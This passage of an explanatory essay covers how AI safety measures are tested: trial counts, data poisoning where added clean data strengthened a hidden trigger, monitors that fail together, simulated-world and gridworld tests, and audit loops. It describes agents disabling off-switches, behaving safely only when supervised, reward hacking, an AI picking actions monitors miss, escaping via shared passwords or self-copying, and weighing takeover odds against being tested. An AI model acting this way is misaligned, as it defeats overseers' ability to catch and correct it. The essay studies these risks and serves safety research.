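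Lind's trial found a remedy that worked but couldn't show which part of the fruit was responsible. He still believed that damp air and other conditions at sea helped cause the disease. In *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), he recommended slowly heating the juice into a syrup that would keep for years, but the heat destroyed much of the vitamin C.

The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice across the fleet in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships. In the 1860s it switched to limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. Many people thought the acid in the fruit cured scurvy, and limes are just as sour as lemons. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed much of that. Hardly anyone noticed that the juice was weaker, because steamships had made voyages shorter and most sailors reached fresh food before they could fall ill. People credited the lime juice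 with protection that came from the fresh food.

The British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 carried lime juice and still suffered badly from scurvy, though its sledge parties mostly travelled without the juice. Other polar travellers had no juice and stayed healthy on fresh meat, which contains a little vitamin C. By the end of the century, some doctors had decided that scurvy was a kind of poisoning from badly preserved meat, and a cure that had worked for decades looked unnecessary.

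In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, reported that guinea pigs developed scurvy on a diet of grain or bread, and that foods such as fresh cabbage and lemon juice protected them. They had been trying to produce a different disease, beriberi, and were lucky in their choice of animal, because most animals make their own vitamin C but guinea pigs, like people, can't. If they had used rats, the vitamin would have been present in every trial and every diet would have looked safe. In 1918 researchers in London used guinea pigs to compare fresh lime juice with fresh lemon juice, and found the lime juice only about a quarter as effective.

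The guinea pig experiments came 160 years after Lind's trial. Ships kept sailing during that time, so doctors had thousands of voyages to compare.

### How many trials it takes to find every sufficient set

Leave-one-out trials take little work, but their results can be incomplete, as the example of the monitor and the locks shows. To know which measures a system can do without, researchers need to find every sufficient set.

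In *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, Ersek Uyanık (2023) studied the same mathematical problem to help people make decisions that involve several criteria, such as which cars count as good. A questioner asks whether an option that meets certain criteria is good enough, which corresponds to running a trial, and tries to find all the sufficient combinations of criteria with as few questions as possible.

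Researchers have to test every sufficient set that would fail if it lost any measure, and every insufficient set that would become safe if it gained any missing measure, because no other trial settles those results. When the system needs all five measures, there is one set of the first kind and there are five of the second, which is why six trials are enough. In the example with the monitor and the locks, there are two sets of the first kind and six of the second, such as the switch with two of the locks. Confirming the pattern therefore takes eight trials, but only if the researchers have already guessed it.

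The hardest pattern for five measures is one where any three are sufficient and no two are. Researchers then have to test all ten pairs and all ten groups of three, which makes 20 trials. In 1966 the mathematician Georges Hansel proved that 20 trials are always enough if people choose them well. For n measures, the worst case is

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. Ten measures can therefore take 252 + 210 = 462 trials.

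| Measures on the list | Full set plus leave-one-out trials | Worst case if extra measures never hurt | All possible sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 462 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 352,716 | 1,048,576 |

An AI company could easily have twenty safety measures, but no company will run 352,716 trials to test them. Many real problems should be easier than this worst case. For example, if the full set fails, one trial shows that no combination of the measures works. But Hansel's procedure doesn't always need fewer trials when the problem is easy. According to *Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions* (2014), it can take at least C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) times as many trials as necessary for n measures, which is 252 times as many for ten measures.

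Knowing something about the measures in advance reduces the number of trials needed. In one of Ersek Uyanık's simulations with three criteria, a questioning method needed 4.65 questions on average, but only 3.8 when it also had a ranking of the criteria by importance. Similarly, an engineer who understands why a monitor is useless without a switch can skip trials. This works only if the engineer is right, and experts can be wrong, as were the many doctors who were sure that acid cured scurvy.

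### Whether an extra measure can make things worse

Hansel's numbers hold only if adding a measure never hurts. A recent experiment gives a clear counterexample.

Suppose a developer has training data that might teach a model bad habits. One precaution is to dilute it with good data. Another is an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour during training. The developer hopes the model will learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction and won't behave that way without it.

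In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for judging its work, all with an inoculation prompt. They then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the bad examples with harmless answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the problem.

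Another of their experiments shows the effect more clearly. They told a copy of the model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training alone didn't explain this, because training for just as long on the original lists produced no German.

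They suggest that the clean data provides a contrast. In the original 5,000 examples, the name Michael always appears together with the task of listing numbers, so either could account for the German influence, and training tends to attribute it to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without that influence, which leaves the name. In their simple statistical model of this, the share of the trait that comes through when someone mentions the name is

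L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task (a) and to the name (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

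The effect depends on the kind of clean data. When the team diluted the bad examples with mathematics problems, the rate of misaligned answers was only 6.0%. The team worked mostly with two small models and poisoned data they had constructed, and they cite earlier studies in which clean data reduced the effect of the poisoned data or made little difference. Dilution may therefore usually be a sensible precaution. But even one exception means that Hansel's numbers are no longer guaranteed, because if measures can interfere with each other, the failure of A, B, C and D together doesn't prove that A and B would fail alone. Researchers would then have to test all 32 sets to be certain about every one.

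Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a different way for safety measures to do harm. Suppose you are certain that a rock climber is going to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will improve her grip but won't prevent the fall. If you give it to her, she'll fall from higher up. They argue that people should likewise expect AI safety measures to make the world worse if a serious failure is bound to happen at some point, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

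They discuss several replies. One is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, which causing damage does not require. Another reply is that people could learn from the first failure. They answer that the argument applies equally to every later climb. A third is that people could try to limit the damage, as a net does for a climber. They think such efforts face the same obstacles and may also delay the first failure.

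The argument depends heavily on failure being certain, although it can still hold if there is some doubt. Suppose that without a measure, a failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people. With the measure, AI becomes more powerful before anything goes wrong, and a failure would kill a million. The measure then saves lives on average only if it brings the chance of failure below 1%. If the later failure would kill only 20,000 people, the chance only has to fall below 50%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how fast the damage grows and how likely the measures are to prevent a failure permanently.

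Withholding the chalk also helps only if an early fall makes the climber stop or become more careful. If she gets up and starts again, the early fall has injured her without preventing the later fall from the top. Cappelen and colleagues are right, though, that people respond to safety measures. A sandbox that works may encourage a company to train a more powerful model sooner. No trial of the sandbox would reveal this, because f(S) describes one system in fixed conditions and the harm comes from what the company decides to build next.

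### What a run of safe results shows

AI systems don't behave in the same way every time, so a safe result may just be luck. If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, then the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely, and call it the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

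p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large. A hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3%. It takes about 3,000 to bring the bound down to one in a thousand. After a single clean trial the bound is 95%, since even a system that fails 19 times out of 20 will pass one trial in 20.

This means the search for sufficient sets takes many more runs. Sets that fail often can be ruled out quickly, but it takes about 3,000 runs to show that a set fails less than once in a thousand. Testing 20 sets could therefore take up to 60,000 runs, and testing 462 could take nearly 1.4 million.

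Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and train software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They considered a tester who begins with no opinion about how often the software fails and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 that it will last another million. To have an even chance that it will last another billion hours, the tester would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about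 114,000 years.

A tester with good reasons to trust the software beforehand would need much less time, but most of the final confidence would then come from those reasons and not from the test. Fixing one fault can also introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time again. AI developers who retrain a model after every bad result have the same problem.

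A clean record can also mean different things depending on what happens after a mistake. To find out whether an AI could complete a long and dangerous task, testers sometimes divide it into steps and start the AI at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test can show if the AI never succeeds. In its example, the AI fails ten times at each of four steps, and the testers want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every mistake sends the AI back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it can keep its progress. Both figures assume that the AI is no more likely to succeed at a step in use than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

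Testers can learn more from each trial if they measure how close the system came to failing. A prompt that nearly always gets a refusal might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each prompt in a small test set, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. They extended this line to make the forecast.

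In one test, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the risk from the single most dangerous prompt across a wider range of test sizes, they underestimated it about a third of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related test with 7,725 queries, in which 30% of the queries were enough to estimate the risk in the rest reliably.

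These methods improve on counting failures, especially for a developer whose model answers billions of prompts. But they work only if the test prompts are the same kind that people will send later. Someone who tested the German-speaking model with thousands of prompts that never mentioned Michael would have had no high scores to extrapolate from.

### Backups that fail together

A measure that looks redundant in every trial may still be worth keeping in case another fails. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a second also misses 10% but fails independently, only 1% will get past both. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to see how far their weaknesses overlap. If the techniques all failed in the same circumstances, using seven would be no safer than using one.

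Software engineers have tried to get independent backups by asking separate teams to write different versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that this made systems more reliable, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that different teams tend to make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other versions are more likely to fail too.

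This can make a big difference even if the two monitors have nothing in common. Suppose 10% of dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and each monitor misses 91% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. But about 83% of the hard ones get past both monitors, so the pair misses about 8.3% of all dangerous actions instead of 1%. An AI that could tell which actions were hard to recognise would choose those, and the second monitor would then be almost useless.

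Trials can measure how often backup monitors miss the same dangerous actions, but the better the monitors are, the more trials it takes. If two monitors each missed one action in 100 and failed independently, both would miss the same action about once in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 dangerous actions without a joint miss. Results from past projects can't replace these trials, because a team that built independent backups last time may not have done so this time.

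Asking what could defeat several measures at once is often more useful. The three locks are a good backup for a monitor that misses unfamiliar kinds of attack, because they don't depend on recognising the attack. But if one administrator's password controls everything, an AI that obtained it could turn off the monitor, disable the switch and open all three exits.

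## Testing in simulated worlds

Engineers usually discover flaws like a shared password when something goes wrong. In a toy universe, an AI could find the password, open every exit and take over without harming anyone outside. Researchers could then reset the world, change one safety measure and run it again. They could also safely remove every known measure at once to check for a hidden one. If the results transferred, people would have rehearsed thousands of times before the first critical try.

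### A sealed world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof singularity" at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about AI that becomes far more intelligent than people. He thought the likeliest way to get such an AI was to let programs evolve inside a simulation, a route that Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) contrasted with copying a human brain. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, listed Chalmers's four rules: create the AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, give it no external input, and go slow. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave the simulation they live in.)

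Chalmers was at least as concerned about information getting into the simulated world as about the AI getting out. "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in," he said. An AI that knew about people and could talk to them might offer to cure diseases in exchange for its freedom. With enough human writing to study, it could work out how to influence anyone watching, even without talking to them.

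Chalmers developed the idea in a paper the following year and concluded that perfectly sealing a simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless, because researchers learn nothing unless they observe it, and what they observe can change what they do. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, since watching an AI in a simulation is safer than giving it a robot body.

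Readers of Wood's report had practical doubts. One pointed out that ordinary programs can often detect when they are running on a simulated computer. Another quoted the cryptography maxim that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves.

Simulating the world in a convenient way can also spoil the test. Video games usually run the physics of the world and the minds of the characters as separate processes, and Chalmers suggested doing the same here to save computing power. An AI that looked inside its own head would then find no brain, and would probably conclude that its mind wasn't physical. Altering its own workings would also be harder, so researchers would learn less about whether it would have tried.

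The method also raises an ethical problem, because it depends on letting worlds fail and starting again. Chalmers wrote that if the simulated AIs were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, and he suggested slowing it down instead.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought people should never release a confined AI, even one that seemed benign. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed. Somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and he thought it would be better if the first one were benign. But before releasing a confined AI, someone has to decide that it has passed enough tests, and the release is itself a critical try.

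### Raising an AI from infancy

Chalmers worries most about an AI that is already more intelligent than the people overseeing it. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang proposed starting much earlier. They argued that an AI able to cope with unfamiliar environments must learn most of what it knows. They also argued that nobody could predict its long-term behaviour, even with the full source code, so researchers would have to build such systems and study them.

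They thought a newly built AI would be like a baby, unable to charm its keepers into releasing it or hide how intelligent it was. The keepers should easily notice if it started improving itself rapidly, acquiring resources or learning about warfare. Even in the most dramatic forecasts, an AI didn't go from harmless to deadly in a single step, so people would have time to intervene. They could teach the AI, refine its design and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

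AI developers instead train language models on an enormous amount of human writing before teaching them how to behave, so the models already have information about persuasion, warfare and computer security. Training on human writing also breaks Chalmers's rule against external input.

Someone could still raise an AI from infancy. But the keepers would gather their most trustworthy evidence while the AI was unable to deceive them, and they would have to notice when that period ended. Bieger and colleagues give good reasons to expect the AI to be safe at first, but their argument gets weaker as the AI learns.

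### Letting the winner choose

The most ambitious version is Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell wants to build AI with something like human empathy and to improve the design by testing it in simulated societies. The agents live at the level of an early civilisation and have no words for computation or simulation. In the most important test, an agent wins power over its world and must choose whether to save it or destroy it. Researchers would then revise the designs of agents that chose badly and repeat the test.

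Cannell's test is a clever response to the story of Bob, the mock dictator who knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. Cannell's agent has no reason to think anyone can overrule it. As far as it can tell, its power is real, so the test comes much closer than ordinary trials to the situation of an AI that really holds power.

Cannell argues that only demonstrations will convince people that an alignment method works, just as the Wright brothers had to show people an aeroplane in flight. He doesn't think the simulation makes an AI safe by itself, since researchers would still need a design that passes tests in a wide range of worlds.

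### What a small world can show

The toy worlds in published experiments are much simpler. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of worlds on boards of at most ten by ten squares. An agent moves one square at a time and receives a visible reward, usually 50 points for reaching a goal and −1 for each step. A hidden score measures how well it did what its designers really wanted.

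In the off-switch world, the direct route to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't frozen, or −100 if it is. Its average is then (42 − 100)/2 = −29 points, while a 12-step detour to press the button first always earns 38. An agent that learns to maximise its reward will therefore press the button, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

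In another world, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score includes the penalty either way, so an agent that avoids the shortcut only when supervised can earn a high reward and still score poorly.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where it differed from the reward. The team had expected this, because neither program had any way to work out what the designers had not specified.

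A result like this proves that a failure is possible, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. For example, a result on a 10-by-10 board could disprove the claim that an agent would never interfere with its off switch unless its designers had given it a desire to survive. The size of the board doesn't matter, because the claim was supposed to hold everywhere.

Researchers can also use a small world to test an explanation of an agent's behaviour. In the whisky world, an agent can pick up a flask for 5 extra points on the way to gold worth 50, but it then moves at random most of the time. Some learning methods estimate how well the agent would do if it always followed its best plan. These methods tend to favour the whisky, because the best plan after drinking it is still to walk straight to the gold. Methods that learn from what the agent actually does, including its random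 moves, should avoid the whisky. When Leike and colleagues let Rainbow learn partly from its actual behaviour, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, as the explanation implies.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Leike and colleagues called the tests minimal safety checks. They thought a program that failed on such a simple board was unlikely to behave safely in the real world, but warned that each hidden score fitted only its own board. They left out some problems, such as how several AIs interact and how people can supervise work they can't easily check, because these were harder to put on a grid.

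### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the off-switch world, the designers' reward is incomplete. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is perfectly correct.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could still find its way through the level, so its skill had transferred without the intended goal.

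*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that more variety in training solved the problem. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the trained agent also found coins in the rest of it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. Before they moved the coin, an agent that had learned to seek coins would have behaved the same as one that had learned to go right.

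Even the test score can overstate an agent's success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It may have picked up most of its coins because they were in its way.

### Language models on the same boards

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) ran two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in five of the 2017 worlds. Each model planned its moves for three episodes, reviewed the results and wrote itself a short list of rules for the next round. In some runs it received an unexplained warning after each dangerous move, and in others it saw only the reward.

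With warnings, the models usually learned the safe behaviour within a round or two. Sonnet stopped pressing the off-switch button. In a world where the agent could get a box permanently stuck in a corner, Sonnet learned that approaching from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. It did less well in the absent supervisor world, where its final scores ranged from 17 to 41, with a median of 25. Gemini got the best safe score there, 41, in every run.

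Without warnings, the models often did worse. In a boat race, Sonnet initially went clockwise, as the designers wanted, but by the last round of the median run it was going the wrong way. Its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so Gallego's term for this, reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend), seems wrong. The feedback may have contributed to the decline, since after every episode the model read that there were no safety warnings, whatever it had done.

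The experiment shows that a language model can infer a hidden rule from yes-or-no warnings in a simple world. But the warnings came directly from the hidden score, arrived immediately and never missed a dangerous move, a safeguard that reality lacks. When Gallego made half of the harmless moves trigger warnings too, the average score fell by 15%, and the score in the supervisor world fell by 59%. He didn't test warnings that miss dangerous moves, which he suspects would be worse.

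### From the toy world to the real one

Researchers who conclude that a safety measure will work on an advanced AI because it works in a toy world are assuming that the toy world contains everything that could defeat the measure, that it contains no protection the real world lacks, and that its agent behaves as the advanced AI would.

A toy world can easily leave out the danger that makes a safety measure necessary. In a world with only one agent, a ban on secret messages between AIs looks redundant because there is no other AI to receive them. Researchers can add a second agent once they think of it, but they can't deliberately add a danger that nobody has recognised. One good reason to build a richer world is that it might produce such a danger by accident.

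Designers can just as easily build in protections without noticing. The walls of a gridworld never break, and none of the agent's four moves can alter the program that counts its points. In Cannell's societies, ignorance is a protection, because an agent that has never heard of computers won't try to copy itself onto one. Even if the agent wins power and saves its world, researchers can't be sure that it would do the same once it knew what else it could do.

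The simulation's limited computing power could protect people in the same way. An AI might need more computing power before it could do anything drastic, so researchers would only see an agent behaving cautiously and waiting.

An agent weak enough to be fooled by a simulation differs in an important way from the AI that people are worried about, while one that can notice the simulation may behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Better simulations would fool more agents, but researchers would still need to know whether a particular agent had been fooled, and they couldn't rely on its answer if they asked.

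Cannell tries to escape the dilemma by separating intelligence from knowledge. Even the most intelligent person in the Bronze Age wouldn't have guessed that she was living in a computer simulation. This is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent agent must see through the test, but it isn't conclusive. People wondered whether life was a dream or a demon's trick long before computers existed, and an agent can likewise suspect that somebody might be judging it without having the right theory of its world.

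### What a model of extinction would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model must contain to help settle whether AI could kill everyone. In their example, Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help them settle this. But if the Moon stands still in the model, they can't use it to check whether Bob's argument is right.

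The corresponding claim about AI is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. Kovarik and his colleagues take no position on whether this is true. They set out one argument for it:

1. People can't specify exactly what they value.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on those surroundings.
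4. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a powerful robot that its makers have told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk or exploit an effect nobody had foreseen.

A model that leaves out any step of the argument can't be used to check it. Kovarik and colleagues therefore derive one condition from each step and add a general condition about how people chose or designed the model. The off-switch gridworld meets none of these five conditions.

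| What the model needs | What the off-switch world has |
| --- | --- |
| Its designers tried to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy | A deliberately abstract board that isolates one problem |
| The things people care about are not basic ingredients of the world | A hidden score that defines good behaviour exactly |
| The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything | Permanent walls and a single working button |
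| Some outcome represents human extinction | No people |
| There is at least one realistic way around restrictions: other agents that respond flexibly, self-copying, restrictions that exist entirely inside the world, or effects unknown to the designers | One agent that can't copy itself, rules that a program enforces from outside, and no effects that the designers don't know about |

It comes closest to meeting the last condition, because the agent can disable the off switch from inside the world. But the agent can't change the walls or its limit of four moves.

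Some of the other gridworlds come closer on individual points. One has an opponent that predicts the agent's choices, but the opponent follows a fixed formula. The boat race copies a loophole from the video game CoastRunners, in which an AI could score points by going in circles. The original loophole counted, to a limited degree, as an effect unknown to the designers, but the gridworld's designers included it on purpose.

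Leike and colleagues built the gridworlds as safety checks, and none of this is a criticism of them for that use. It does mean that an agent's good behaviour in a gridworld is almost no evidence about whether the extinction argument is correct.

A perfect simulation of our world would meet all five conditions, but it would be too complicated to analyse. For a rigorous theoretical result, Kovarik and colleagues also want an outstanding team of experts to be able to find an AI's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but each of the five conditions makes it harder.

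The alternative is to experiment, but informative experiments might require increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger researchers were trying to assess. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI-caused extinction might be "a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods". The risk could be real even if nobody could safely demonstrate it beforehand.

They suggest that every suitable model may be too complex, but they don't prove it. Their argument also assumes an AI that can pursue its goal without practical limits, which may never exist. They suggest that researchers might divide the problem into smaller questions and study each one in a manageable model. The gridworlds can help with that, but flaws that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, a slightly wrong goal and weak restrictions may each do little damage unless an AI has both.

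If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a convincing model is not a good reason to dismiss the risk. But it isn't evidence for the risk either, because a harmless technology could be equally hard to analyse.

### Whether an AI could tell

Cannell's simulated societies would meet several of these conditions better than a gridworld does. They contain other agents, and the winner can destroy everyone. Cannell thinks they don't have to look much like Earth, because intelligence and alignment depend very little on the physics of the world. An agent can be clever and care about its neighbours in a world with magic or in one with steam engines.

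This is easier to believe about intelligence than about alignment. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. But training on a wider range of coin positions fixed the problem, and Cannell wants a wide range of worlds for the same reason. The experiment doesn't show how wide the range has to be for a system that will eventually learn about computers, its own code and the people who tested it.

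Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a simulation could keep fooling an AI of this kind. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they discuss a proposal they say they have heard from senior people at AI companies. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. When the AI reached the real world, it might suspect that it was in another simulation and decide not to risk a takeover.

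They give several reasons why the AI would know the difference. Reality contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, including physical laws and evolved primates that could have produced it, while the laws of Minecraft could not have. Reality also contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI, whereas most simulated environments are much smaller than the AI. Finally, the AI's actions in reality can draw intelligent responses on an enormous scale. If a superhuman AI made a trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day. A simulator could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that each reflected human intelligence.

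These reasons are fairly convincing when the AI is very capable and has broad access to the world. They are weaker when it sees only short text messages, since it can't inspect the laws of physics or watch a market react. But an AI with so little access would also find it hard to take over.

Cannell and his critics are partly talking about different moments. Cannell's plan depends on an agent not realising that it is in a simulation, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI in the real world would realise that it had left one. Both could be right, in which case the AI would discover, just as it gained real power, that its old world had been a test and that its makers had been checking whether it was kind. Researchers could rehearse this moment by releasing the AI into a second simulation, but they would then have to make that one convincing too.

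An AI might be unsure whether its world is simulated even if nobody tried to trick it. In a reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) argued that if advanced civilisations are likely to create simulated minds, we are probably simulated. An AI could reason the same way. Prinz also suggested that our creators would destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, perhaps millions at a time, with their creators collecting the statistics afterward. An AI that agreed with Chalmers would have less reason to expect anyone to intervene.

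The doubt would protect people only if the AI also believed that the simulators cared how it treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason for it to believe this.

Suppose it did, and that it gave a probability p to being in a test where a takeover attempt would lead to punishment. Let G be what it would gain from a real takeover and L what it would lose if this was a test. It would hold back only if pL > (1 − p)G, or

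p > G/(G + L).

If it had nine times as much to gain as to lose, it would have to be more than 90% sure that it was in a test.

If an AI's doubt about whether it was in a simulation were strong enough to stop a takeover, it would also make simulated tests less informative. An AI that behaved well because it might be in a simulation would do so in every simulation, whether or not it was aligned. A company that encouraged this doubt as a safety measure would therefore lose one way to find out what the AI would do without it.

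## Experiments on weaker AI systems

AI companies mostly study the systems they already have. The usual plan is to find training methods and tests that work on their strongest model, apply them to the next one and fix whatever goes wrong. As AI gets better at research, the companies give it more of this work. They hope that an aligned AI about as good as a human researcher will help align a better one, which will help with the one after that.

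AI agents have already begun to take over research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. Between March and October 2026, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures cover AI research in general. Alignment research may be harder to hand over because its answers are often harder to check.

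### Catching mistakes and trying again

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, set out a detailed version of the plan in 2025, in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. A child who bowls for the first time will probably throw the ball into the gutter, but bumpers along the gutters will keep it going toward the pins. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at it will succeed. He wants developers to get very good at noticing when an attempt has failed, using this procedure:

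1. Start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not yet how to behave.
2. Train it to be a helpful, harmless and honest agent.
3. Audit it for misalignment at several points during training, using many methods at once.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, quickly look for the approximate cause.
5. Rewind the training as far as necessary and try again, using what the failure taught you.
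6. Repeat until the model appears to be well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, change plans.
7. Release the model gradually and monitor it. If serious warning signs appear, go back to step 4.

The hypothesis behind the procedure is that developers are fairly likely to reach a model with no remaining warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman applies this hypothesis only to AI at roughly the level of human experts.

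Some evidence supports the first part. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found signs of reward hacking, in this case cheating on coding tasks. The company adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem.

The second part is harder to check, and it depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If 50 of every 100 training attempts produce a misaligned model, the audits will pass 50 aligned models and 5 misaligned ones, so about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90 of the 100 attempts go wrong, the same audits will pass 10 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones, so nearly half of the models that pass are misaligned. A developer who has had to start over many times should therefore trust the eventual pass less, since the repeated failures suggest that training often goes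 wrong.

Repeating the loop can also make the audits less reliable. Each time developers change the training after a failed audit, they favour models that pass audits, including models that pass by evading them. If the catch rate in the second case fell to 50%, about 82% of the models that passed would be misaligned. Bowman acknowledges this problem, but thinks a developer with a full set of excellent bumpers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three might be unlucky after a handful. He suggests adding new kinds of audit late in the process, when the training has had no chance to adapt to them.

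He also recommends having a team of researchers who know every bumper try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they succeed, the bumpers are inadequate, but failure gives the developer only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Bowman expects both parts of the hypothesis to start failing once AI reasons much better than people do. Existing training methods may no longer produce an aligned model, and the AI may evade audits in ways no human tester would think of. By then, he hopes to have trustworthy AI systems that can help with the research. The plan therefore aims only to get one generation of AI right, and leaves the work of aligning the most capable systems to that generation.

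### Laboratory mice for misalignment

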